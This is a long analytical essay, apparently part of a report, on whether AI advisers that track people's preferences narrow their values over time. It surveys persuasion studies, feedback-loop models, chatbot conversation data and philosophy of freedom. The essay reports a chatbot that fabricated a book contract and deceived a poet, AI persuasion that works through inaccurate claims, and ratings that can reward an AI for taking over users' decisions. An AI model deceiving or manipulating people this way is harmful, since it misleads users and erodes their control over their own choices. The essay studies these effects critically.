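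All these assistants pushed towards a position the researchers had chosen, rather than towards whatever the person already preferred. The writing experiments therefore support the premise that advice influences people, but they don't test the feedback loop in the claim.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to showing a feedback loop. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer to the same question, and could then change their own. They changed their answer in 33 per cent of trials in which the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent of those in which it agreed. Repeated contact with the AI also increased the bias in their judgements. However, judging faces is very different from deciding how to live.

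### How much persuasion survives ten months

In the writing experiments, participants answered the surveys right after the task, and in 2023 the researchers who ran the first experiment were still studying how long the effects last. Research on deliberate persuasion offers better figures. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

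The AIs, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 8.2 points further than randomly recruited members of the public. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They were at a disadvantage mostly because they were slower, taking 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AIs wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AIs to human length and speed, the AIs did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

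People changed their views more in conversations that contained more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. An AI could apparently be this persuasive while telling only the truth, which is relevant because the AI this report considers is truthful.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated the same proposals. The table shows the average shift for these people, compared with the control group.

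| Persuader | Points straight after | Points 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4, too small to tell from zero |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up.

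These figures are consistent with values drifting back, but they don't rule out a cumulative effect, because people may talk to an AI far more often than once. If the effect fades at a constant rate, falling from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months, the typical gap for most participants, means losing about 17 per cent each month. One conversation a year would then have little lasting effect. If monthly conversations each had the same effect as the first, they would build up to a shift of about 74 points, which is more than a person who starts in the middle of the scale can move.

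Alternatively, most of the effect may fade within days, leaving a permanent 1.9 points. In that case, a year of monthly conversations would add about 23 points, and the total would keep growing. Two measurements aren't enough to distinguish this pattern from the other, in which the total levels off.

Both calculations probably overestimate the AI's effect, since a tenth conversation on the same subject is unlikely to work as well as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it. Part of this difference may reflect how little room the second group had to move. But an AI that recommends what people already like is always dealing with people like those in the second group. The researchers call for tests of whether repeated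 conversations sustain or compound the effects.

### When the AI also learns from its users

In the experiments so far, the AI influenced the person. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) also considers how people influence the AI. Developers train language models on what people write and on which answers they prefer. The models repeat the views they have learned, users adopt some of them, and developers then train the models on those views again. Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

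Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown number. At every step each user makes a new measurement, which contains some random error. The user combines their own estimate with the AI's, giving more weight to whichever is more precise, and the AI combines the users' estimates in the same way. Precision here is the reciprocal of the variance, so it measures confidence. It changes according to

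q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

where p is the precision each agent gets from its own measurements, q is the precision of its combined belief, and the matrix W records trust. The AI accepts a fraction λ₁ of each user's stated precision, and each user accepts a fraction λ₂ of the AI's. Users do not talk to each other. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, then with probability 1 nobody's does.

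The cause is double counting. Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs, and the AI makes the same mistake with the users' beliefs. With 100 users and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.12, confidence grows by a factor of 1.44 each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. After 25 rounds, the confidence from early measurements has grown about 9,000-fold. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they can no longer correct errors in the early ones. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.08, the factor is 0.64, and the recycled confidence shrinks toward zero.

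With 100 users, fractions barely above 0.1 are thus enough if the AI adds up the precision of its users. The condition is harder to meet if the AI averages their precision instead, because λ₁ is then 1/(N − 1) and the condition reduces to λ₂ > 1. Users would then have to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so a huge number of users does not guarantee lock-in.

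The model also differs from the claim because its AI makes an error. The model concerns a question with a true answer, and the AI gets it wrong because it ignores its own influence on the people it learns from. An AI that tracked this influence could correct for it. In the simulation by Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, choices narrow even though the AI makes no error about what people currently value.

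Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play people with opinions on four contested questions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and sent back a summary. The simulated people then revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

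Opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four questions. On one, the simulated people started out divided, with an average close to 0.5, and were clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The convergence held across eight runs. The result is less informative about real people, who don't consult one authority 200 times in a row under instructions to update. The simulated people also encountered no new evidence along the way, and Qiu and colleagues want later simulations to include it.

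### Conversations before and after a new model

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. It covers 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over 12 months. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest, and arranged these in a tree, with broad subjects branching into specific ones. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

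They measured diversity by drawing two concepts at random and finding the smallest branch that contains both. The score is 1 if the concepts are typically unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 0.5 means the smallest branch containing a typical pair holds about one in 2,300 of all concepts.

If the loop reduces diversity, users' messages should become less varied over time. They did with GPT-4, but with GPT-3.5-turbo the variety of concepts about morality, politics and religion increased. When the researchers included every subject, variety fell for both models.

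They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, since developers would have trained the newer version on more recent human data. The switch would produce a sharp bend in the line, whereas most other influences on what people write change gradually. On the main measure, the bend appeared at all three switches for which they had data. Other measures of diversity mostly showed the same pattern, but one turned upwards after the last switch in GPT-3.5-turbo. Statistical significance in these tests means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the drop was large.

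A fall in this pooled measure could mean that users were growing more alike, or that each was writing about fewer things. Qiu and colleagues distinguished between these only for the most active 1 per cent of users, by testing whether the variety in each person's own messages fell after the switches. All six versions of the test showed a fall, but only two were statistically significant, and the version using the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The evidence is therefore weakest on whether individuals narrow, which is the question that matters most for the claim.

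Qiu and colleagues describe their results as early-stage. They could not rule out every other influence, and say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. Messages to a chatbot also reflect what people use it for, so someone who stops asking it about religion and starts asking it to fix spreadsheets has not necessarily lost interest in religion. The researchers' preferred next step is a randomised trial.

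### Groups that become more alike

Scientific research offers a much larger record of what people choose to work on. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. A language model turned each paper into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. The researchers then drew equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers and compared how much of the space each batch covered.

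The AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics. The range was narrower in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Individual careers still seemed to gain, as scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

The comparison does not show that science as a whole became 4.63 per cent narrower. AI papers make up only 0.75 per cent of the sample, and if other researchers still covered as wide a range as before, adding a small cluster of papers would not narrow the whole. The cluster could matter more as AI use spreads, which is happening fast.

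The mechanism also differs from the one in the claim. Most of the AI methods in the sample were older statistical tools, which analyse data and don't advise anyone on what to study. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers were concentrated in topics with plentiful data, because the tools work best there. Scientists may have moved to those topics without any change in their values.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that adopting AI is associated with research that is more novel and more cited. How researchers used AI mattered a great deal, and work that adapted it creatively to a field's problems stood out for novel subject matter. The two results could both be right, because individual papers can combine ideas in unusual ways while crowding into the same data-rich areas. Neither result comes from an experiment that randomly assigned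 AI to scientists, and ambitious researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools.

Language models could make people more alike more directly if they all gave similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they do for open-ended requests, and its best-known example was that their metaphors for time fell into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the metaphors did not divide that way. They also objected to comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. They found that a change in the prompt reliably made answers more varied, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

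Similar answers from an AI limit only the options people are offered. People can still ask again, ask differently or ignore the answer. But there is some evidence that the similarity carries over into what they write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises an experiment in which Indian authors writing with an AI described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms, closer to Western norms. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that many people using the same biased model could shift in the same direction. The population might then hold a narrower range of views, even if each person could still choose among as many activities as before.

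### Users who hand over their judgement

People can also narrow their own choices by letting an AI decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or did the research with its data, which outsiders can't easily obtain. A language model rated each conversation, and its ratings were within one severity level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases.

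The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They mostly rated each conversation's potential to have these effects, because an outsider can rarely tell what someone truly values. They also looked for signs that the effects had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

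| What could go wrong | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements taken over from the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions that don't fit the person's values | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but they depend heavily on the subject. Most conversations about software or science raised no concern. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1 per cent for software development. In some conversations, people asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and came back for the next message.

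Following advice in this way is different from coming to value what the AI recommends. The regretful users, for example, did what Claude suggested and found that it wasn't what they wanted. A person whose values had shifted as the claim predicts would have nothing to regret and would leave no sign in the conversation, so the method would miss the people the claim is about. Because it treats each conversation separately, it also can't detect whether anyone's choices narrowed from one month to the next.

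Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential positively more often than conversations in general. Conversations with signs that users regretted their actions received positive ratings much less often than average. Training on immediate ratings could therefore reward an AI for taking over decisions if regret comes too late to affect the rating. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite the AI to take over. A standard preference model, which predicts the ratings people would give, picked the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. Picking the highest-rated answer did not much change how often the AI took over, so this particular model gave little incentive in either direction.

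Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least moderate disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The researchers do not attribute it to any single cause. Users may have become more trusting or more willing to disclose personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

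### Mixed results and wider choices

Recommender systems are closer to the claim than chatbots are, because they track each person's preferences and act on them repeatedly. Experiments on them have produced conflicting results. In their review of the research, Qiu and colleagues list randomised trials that found echo chambers, in which repeated recommendations of one agreeable view entrench a person's opinions, and other studies that found none. They cite work by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) on both sides. Systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion.

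A trial that finds no effect should count as evidence, particularly against the idea that any recommender will quickly narrow its users' interests. It is weaker evidence against a slow, cumulative effect. In the earlier calculations, the nudges from 100 recommendations added up to only about a sixteenth of the gap that drift alone typically opened between two options. A trial of that length would almost certainly find nothing, even if one option would eventually take over. The slow pace is also a problem for supporters of the claim, because if an effect takes thousands of recommendations to appear, there is more time in which boredom, illness, new friends or a change of job could disrupt it.

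Qiu and colleagues also point out that recommenders adapt to each person, whereas developers have mostly trained chatbots to suit their users as a group. If both narrow anything, a recommender would probably reinforce different habits in different people, while a chatbot would probably make people more alike. More personal chatbots would combine features of both, and results from either would poorly predict their effects.

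AI can also expand what people are able to do. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied a new topic. These students scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and the gain was still there a week later. They spent less time writing and more time looking for information. Students who have learned a subject can do things they could not do before, so this is a small gain in available options, which almost none of the other studies measure. The experiment does not show whether the students later explored more subjects or relied on the AI for the same ones.

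### The experiment that would settle more

None of these studies follows the same people for months, records their choices throughout, and compares advice that fits their values with advice that does not. Such a trial would take a lot of work, but it could be done with existing technology.

Researchers could start with a menu of a dozen evening activities. For the first month, participants would have no assistant. They would record what they did each evening and rate how much they valued every activity on the menu. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of three groups for six months:

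- In the first group, an assistant recommends whichever activity the person currently rates highest.
- In the second, each person gets the recommendations that the assistant made for someone in the first group who started out with similar ratings.
- The third group has no assistant.

The important comparison is with the second group, which gets as many recommendations as the first, in the same words and repeated as often. The only difference is that the advice no longer responds to changes in their own values. If choices narrowed more in the first group, the cause would be the advice responding to people's values. Frequent ratings on a short menu would also give the assistant far better knowledge of people's preferences than any chatbot has, bringing the test closer to a perfectly informed AI. All three groups would have to rate activities equally often, because rating them might affect how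 people feel about them.

After six months, researchers would withdraw the assistants but keep collecting the records and ratings for at least another six. One week of follow-up, as in the study of undergraduates, would be too short. If a shift in values faded at the constant rate calculated from the persuasion experiments, it would shrink by only about 4 per cent in a week and take three and a half months to shrink by half. Ratings every few weeks would show whether the loss was steady or came mostly at the start.

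Each month, the researchers would calculate each person's effective number of chosen activities and, separately, how similar people's choices were within each group. Some weeks of the six months should have no recommendations, to test whether people still picked the same activity when nobody suggested it. The researchers could also occasionally ask participants to do something they had neglected, to check that it was still available to them. The main explanations predict different results.

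| Explanation | While the assistants are in use | After they disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Values reinforce themselves | Choices narrow most in the first group, even in weeks without advice | They stay narrow or narrow further |
| Values drift back | Choices narrow most in the first group | They widen over weeks or months |
| People simply follow advice | Choices narrow in both groups with an assistant, but only when it gives advice | They widen at once |
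| People settle on what suits them | Choices narrow equally in all three groups | The groups remain alike |

The trial might need only a few hundred people. If the effective number of activities varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, about 175 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the first month's records correlated with later ones at 0.7, about 90 per group would be enough. The researchers would need to recruit more because many participants would drop out over a year, but Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 2,782 people.

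Testing the loop through training would require a larger study, because users who share one AI all influence the same model. Researchers would need many separate communities, each with its own copy of the model. They would retrain half of the copies on what their users wrote and leave the rest unchanged, then compare how varied the communities became. Qiu and colleagues think companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run randomised studies this large. For outsiders, they suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers before the user sees them.

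## Judging whether the person has lost anything

Even a clear result from such a trial would not settle whether anyone was worse off. The person in the simulation ends up with more reward than they would have had without the AI, and all four actions are still available, though the person now chooses fewer of them. Mitelut and colleagues count this narrowing as a harm because they think agency is necessary for human well-being. They also want research on the harms of AI to include harms to basic human rights. But someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants can accept the simulation's results and see no harm.

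### The case that the person has lost nothing

The person in the cooking example now cooks almost every evening and enjoys their evenings more than they used to. Nobody lied to them or stopped them from doing anything, and they could still go for a walk tomorrow if they wanted to. We would have to overrule their own judgement of their life to call them worse off.

Their earlier self has no grounds for complaint either. At the start they valued all four activities about equally, so by those values an evening of cooking is about as good as an evening of any of the others. Bob's case is different because an AI turned him into a conspiracy theorist, which his original self would have hated.

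A low effective number of options is also common in lives that people admire. A violinist who practises every evening would not obviously be better off dividing her time equally between four hobbies.

The argument requires only that the person be no worse off than before. It does not depend on the person's higher reward, which the nudges help to produce.

A person who wanted variety at the start may be worse off. In the example of activities A and B, the myopic AI eventually recommended only B to such a person. By that person's starting values, each of those later steps is worth 0.9, whereas alternating would have been worth about 1.15 per step. Even someone who cares only about satisfying preferences can call that a loss if they count the starting preferences.

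### Open doors and the people who control them

A person could also be content but less free. In a 1958 essay, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of obstacles and interference, from positive liberty, which involves control over one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares options to doors. Negative liberty is about how many are open, and positive liberty is more about "going through the right doors for the right reasons".

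By the negative standard, the person who cooks every evening is as free as before, because four options are still open, whether or not they want to take them. In 2011, the political philosopher Philip Pettit built on an argument of Berlin's to explain why unwanted options count. If freedom meant only being able to do what one wants, prisoners could free themselves by learning to love their cells. That is absurd, so freedom must depend on unwanted options as well as wanted ones.

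This may seem to help Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, because nobody can now defend the AI by pointing out that the person doesn't miss the other three activities, but it also undermines their complaint. Losing the desire for an option doesn't make it unavailable, just as it doesn't restore an option that was already unavailable. The narrowing becomes a loss of negative liberty only when an unwanted option stops being available, as in the mouse's world, where the AI removes whole squares and the mouse's contentment would not excuse the loss.

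Pettit went further, using the example of a doorkeeper who can shut any door but leaves them all open for people who flatter him. Pettit argued that if we can't gain freedom by changing what we want, we can't gain it by flattery either. He concluded that freedom requires non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with our choices at will, whether or not they use it.

The simulated AI cannot remove any of the person's options. In real life, whoever ran such an AI could change which activity it recommended and gradually redirect what people want. If domination includes power over someone's wants as well as their options, this power is domination unless the person can inspect the advice, refuse it or switch it off. That would be true even if the operator used the power to keep all four activities perfectly balanced. The ideal of non-domination is therefore a reason to object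 to unaccountable advisers, whether or not they narrow people's choices.

We can't tell from the simulation whether the person has positive liberty. The encyclopedia's example of someone who lacks it is a person who fails to control a passion that they would rather be rid of. The simulated person has a value for each action but no attitude towards those values, so we can't say whether they would rather be rid of any of them.

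### Counting the options on a menu

Economists have tried to measure how much freedom a menu, or set of available options, gives a person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three plausible axioms:

1. Any two menus with a single option give equal freedom, because neither gives any choice.
2. A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
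3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they rank.

Together, the axioms allow menus to be ranked only by their number of options. By the first axiom, cooking alone gives as much freedom as walking alone. Adding reading to both shows that cooking and reading give as much freedom as walking and reading. The same method shows that all pairs give equal freedom. By the second axiom, cooking and reading give more freedom than reading alone. Adding walking to both shows that three options give more freedom than two. Repeating these steps extends the result to menus of any size.

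Van Hees (2004) reports in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that Pattanaik and Xu themselves regarded their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, because counting options is too naive to be right. For example, being able to travel only by train gives as much freedom as having only a blue car. If we add a red car to each, the third axiom implies that a train and a red car give no more freedom than a blue car and a red car.

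Van Hees tried to repair the third axiom by considering how much the new option differs from those already on the menu. If two menus rank equally before the new option is added to both, the menu that differs more from it should then rank higher. If one menu already ranks higher, it should stay higher unless the new option differs more from the other menu.

This leads to a contradiction if we measure the difference between an option and a menu by the distance to the closest option on that menu. Suppose one menu offers only a one-week holiday and another offers only a four-week holiday. Adding a three-week holiday to both puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one than from four. A two-week holiday is one week from the nearest option on each menu, so adding it leaves {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday first, {2, 4} is ahead of {1, 2},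 and adding the three-week holiday then leaves {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3}. Van Hees found similar contradictions with other ways of measuring the distance.

The menu contains the same four options before and after the narrowing, so any measure of variety that depends only on the menu gives the same result both times. A better measure of variety would therefore not help the critics of the simulated AI.

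### What flexibility is worth

On a second approach, options are valuable because people may not know what they will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modeled people who choose a menu now and pick an option from it later. Such a person may strictly prefer a menu with both cooking and walking to a menu with either alone, even though they will pick only one. Kreps showed that such a person chooses as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

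Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a version by the economist Kenneth Arrow that gives each possible taste a probability. The value of a menu M is then

V(M) = Σ pₛ × max uₛ(x),

where pₛ is the probability that the person will have taste s, uₛ(x) is the value of option x to someone with that taste, and the maximum covers the options on the menu. In words, we find the best option for each possible taste and average the results.

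Suppose a person will choose between cooking and walking, and is equally likely to prefer either one on the day. The activity they prefer will be worth 10 to them and the other 4. Keeping both options is worth 10, because the person can pick whichever they prefer. Keeping only cooking is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 on average, so the flexibility of having both is worth 3. That flexibility is worth less if the person is more likely to prefer cooking.

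| Chance that they will prefer cooking | Value of keeping both | Value of keeping only cooking | Value of flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 80% | 10 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

As an AI gradually fixes the person's taste for cooking, the person moves down the rows of the table. In the last row, walking adds nothing, so by this measure the person would lose nothing if it were removed. The value of the full menu stays at 10 in every row, so the formula shows no loss from the change in taste. If the nudges raise the value of cooking to 15, the formula shows a gain.

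Foster asks why the other options would have any value if a person's preference were fixed and known. A perfectly informed AI knows the preference, and by always recommending the option the person most prefers, it helps keep that preference fixed.

Using the tastes a reasonable person might have, instead of those this person is still likely to have, doesn't solve the problem. Walking then keeps its value after the AI has settled the person's taste, and the menu hasn't changed, so this measure doesn't fall either.

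The range of tastes the person might develop has shrunk. We could call that a loss in itself, but losing a possible taste is sometimes a benefit. For example, a recovering gambler is usually glad to be less likely to want to gamble again.

The measure does show a loss if an option disappears and the taste for it later returns. If the person gives up the option of walking while they are certain to prefer cooking, they appear to lose nothing. But if the AI then stops giving advice and their tastes drift back to even odds, their menu is worth 7 instead of 10. An AI that removed unused options could therefore destroy something worth 3 while correctly calculating, from the person's current tastes, that it was worth nothing.

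### Wants that adapt to circumstances

Some philosophers object to taking people's wants at face value. In the fable of the sour grapes, a fox who cannot reach some grapes tells himself that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to describe wants that people give up because they can't satisfy them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, the adjustment happens below awareness, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He objects to this process, and his objection doesn't depend on any objective standard of well-being.

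Amartya Sen, an economist, and Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher, were more concerned with people who want little because they have been deprived. Such people may say their lives are going well, so Sen and Nussbaum consider what people have reason to value as well as what they do value. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* applies this idea to young people who had rejected higher education. A young person who never wanted to go to university may be content, but that alone doesn't show that they had a fair chance to want it. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and she relies instead on a list of central human capabilities.

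This criticism has limits. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators are willing to disregard adaptive preferences entirely. A defender of preference satisfaction could also reply that deprived people often don't prefer their lives, but are making the best of a bad situation and would choose differently if they had other options and knew about them. Their preferences would then reveal the harm if we asked about those options.

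The simulated person passes this test because they have other options and still choose cooking. The fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, whereas the simulated person stops wanting to walk even though nothing prevents it. Elster's objection would apply if, for example, the friend moved away first and the person then decided that phone calls had always been dull.

Nussbaum's list gives no reason to condemn the outcome either, since capabilities concern what people are able to do, and someone who does not keep up friendships may still be able to. But if years without a phone call left the person unable to form friendships, Nussbaum could call that a loss even if they were happy alone.

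### A teacher and a recommender

Suppose two people each spend 97 per cent of their evenings on one activity. One plays the violin because a teacher inspired a lifelong love of it, and the other cooks because a recommender kept suggesting it. Both are content, have three other activities available, and have an effective number of about 1.2. Many people would consider the teacher's influence a gift but feel uneasy about the recommender's. The end result can't explain these different reactions, so the explanation must lie in how the two tastes arose.

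Foster's example of Jill, a new graduate who becomes a teacher, supports looking at the process. Society might have closed other careers to her, a local chieftain might have pressured her into wanting this one, or an official might have chosen for her. Any of these may change how we judge the result, even if she would have become a teacher anyway. The simulation comes closest to the second case, but without any pressure.

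The philosopher John Christman has proposed that a desire is a person's own, roughly, if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to that process. They must also be able to reflect on that process without anything distorting their judgement.

The violinist probably passes Christman's test. She knew that the teacher was trying to interest her in music, she could hear for herself what made a piece good, and she could have stopped going to lessons. The recommender's influence consisted of thousands of increases too small to notice. A user who had this explained to them might not mind, or might object that one pleasant evening had settled how they would spend the next ten years. By this test, the same narrowing could wrong one user and not another.

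Chance cannot distinguish the two cases, because it matters in both. The violinist might have spent her life playing chess if she'd had a brilliant chess teacher instead. The distinction between good and bad influence is also less sharp than it seems, since teachers work partly through praise and charm, and a recommender may offer recipes that make cooking more rewarding.

Mitelut and colleagues discuss the possibility that outside systems might decode people's intentions before the people are aware of them. An AI that acted on such signals could strengthen a want before the person had a chance to reflect on it, which would make Christman's test harder to apply.

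AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann similarly distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of online posts. She argues from three premises: human values can change, some changes are problematic and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. She has suggested self-determination, the person's own control over the change, as a way to tell the two kinds apart.

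In a workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann adds that AI systems should not forestall legitimate changes either. Preserving someone's starting values is no solution, because it would stop them from growing into new ones. A recommender that follows the leading option could have a similar effect. If reading would have overtaken cooking in the fifth year, but steady nudges kept cooking ahead, the AI has prevented a change in the person's values. Whether it did wrong depends on what would have caused that change. In the simulation, the change would come from random drift, which makes it less obviously worth protecting than one that comes from reading a good book.

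### Selecting options without making a serious choice

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that people can keep selecting among options while losing the ability to make serious choices. Ji adapts terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Opting means facing a decision that will change one's life and may be irreversible, while understanding what one is giving up. Converting means moving a person into a new outlook in a way that overrides their agency. Drifting means making a series of small decisions without realising that they add up to a major commitment.

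These terms describe how a person enters a future, not how good that future is. Ji accepts that someone may find a life they drifted into satisfying and one they opted for painful. The illusion of opting arises when AI preserves the outward signs of choice while moving people towards conversion or drift. It can arise even when people have plenty of options.

One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. A chatbot praised his poems, claimed to have negotiated a contract with a 100,000 yuan advance, and sent him to a meeting that never happened. He later took more than five hundred pages of chat records to the company's office. The chatbot made up the contract, whereas the AI in the claim by Mitelut and colleagues is truthful. In Ji's second example, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level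 jobs that the degree leads to. This example is closer to the claim because nobody has deceived the student in the way the chatbot deceived the guard.

Ji accepts that influence is unavoidable, since families, teachers and markets also shape what people aspire to. But Ji worries that AI can compress many slow influences, which a person could still question, into a single path that seems to be their own choice before they have had time to test it. This suggests another difference between the teacher and the recommender. The violinist spent years practising, failing and comparing herself with others before music became her life, and she had other people to talk to about it. The same recommendation can also have more influence on someone with few trusted guides and little room for mistakes.

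Cooking dinner is not a momentous decision, so on any single evening the simulated person doesn't lose the ability to opt. But 10,000 evenings could be drift in Ji's sense if they transformed the person and were hard to reverse, and the person never asked whether they wanted such a life. The simulation doesn't represent any of these conditions. They are also hard to observe, because a person who drifted into a career and one who deliberately chose it may look the same from outside. Ji proposes testing whether AI systems expand or narrow people's capacity to deliberate about their aims, compare alternatives and change course, but does not run the test on any system.

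### What would make the outcome a harm

Under each of these views, the facts of the simulation are not enough to make the outcome a harm. The table shows what else would have to be true.

| View | Missing fact that would make the outcome a harm |
|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction | The person wanted variety at the start, and their starting values count |
| Negative liberty, or counting options | An unused option has become unavailable |
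| Non-domination | Someone can redirect the advice at will, and the person cannot check or refuse it |
| Positive liberty | The person would rather be rid of the taste that now fills their evenings |
| Flexibility | An option has disappeared, and the person may want it again |
| Elster on adaptive preferences | The person stopped wanting an option because it was out of reach |
| Sen and Nussbaum | The person can no longer do something they have reason to value |
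| Christman and Ammann | The person would have resisted the influence if they had understood it, or had no control over it |
| Ji | The person became committed to a way of life without ever facing it as a choice |
| Agency as a requirement for well-being | The person has become less able to choose and achieve other valuable goals |

Christman's and Ammann's accounts come closest to explaining why the recommender seems troubling even when the person is content and every option is available. The trial of evening activities could help apply them. In the first month, before anyone had an assistant, researchers could tell participants how one might affect their tastes and ask whether they would object. At the end, they could show each person their records and ask again. A person who had no objection either time would have little to complain about. If someone objected at first but not at the end,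 the advice might have caused their later approval, and the researchers would still have to decide which answer to trust.

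## Judging whether the loss could become catastrophic

The narrowing may harm the person who cooks every evening, but harm to one person's evenings is not a catastrophe. Mitelut and colleagues, however, call the outcome of their simulation "catastrophic for humanity's future". They fear what they call the domestication of humans, in which people give up most of their control over the world in return for little more than the satisfaction of their basic drives. They consider this an existential risk, a term that covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

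To get from one person's evenings to that outcome, four more things have to happen:

1. Many people narrow in the same direction.
2. The options they neglect stop being available.
3. The change cannot be undone.
4. It reaches political and economic control.

### A million people and four options

Suppose a million people each settle at random on one of four options. Each option ends up with 250,000 people, give or take a few hundred. The effective number of chosen options is 1 for each person but 4 for society as a whole. If one shared system leads everyone to settle on the same option, society's number falls to 1.

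The table shows some cases in between. A shared system steers part of the population to one option, and everyone else settles at random.

| Share steered | People on the favoured option | People on each other option | Society's effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250,000 | 250,000 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 625,000 | 125,000 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 925,000 | 25,000 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 992,500 | 2,500 | 1.1 |

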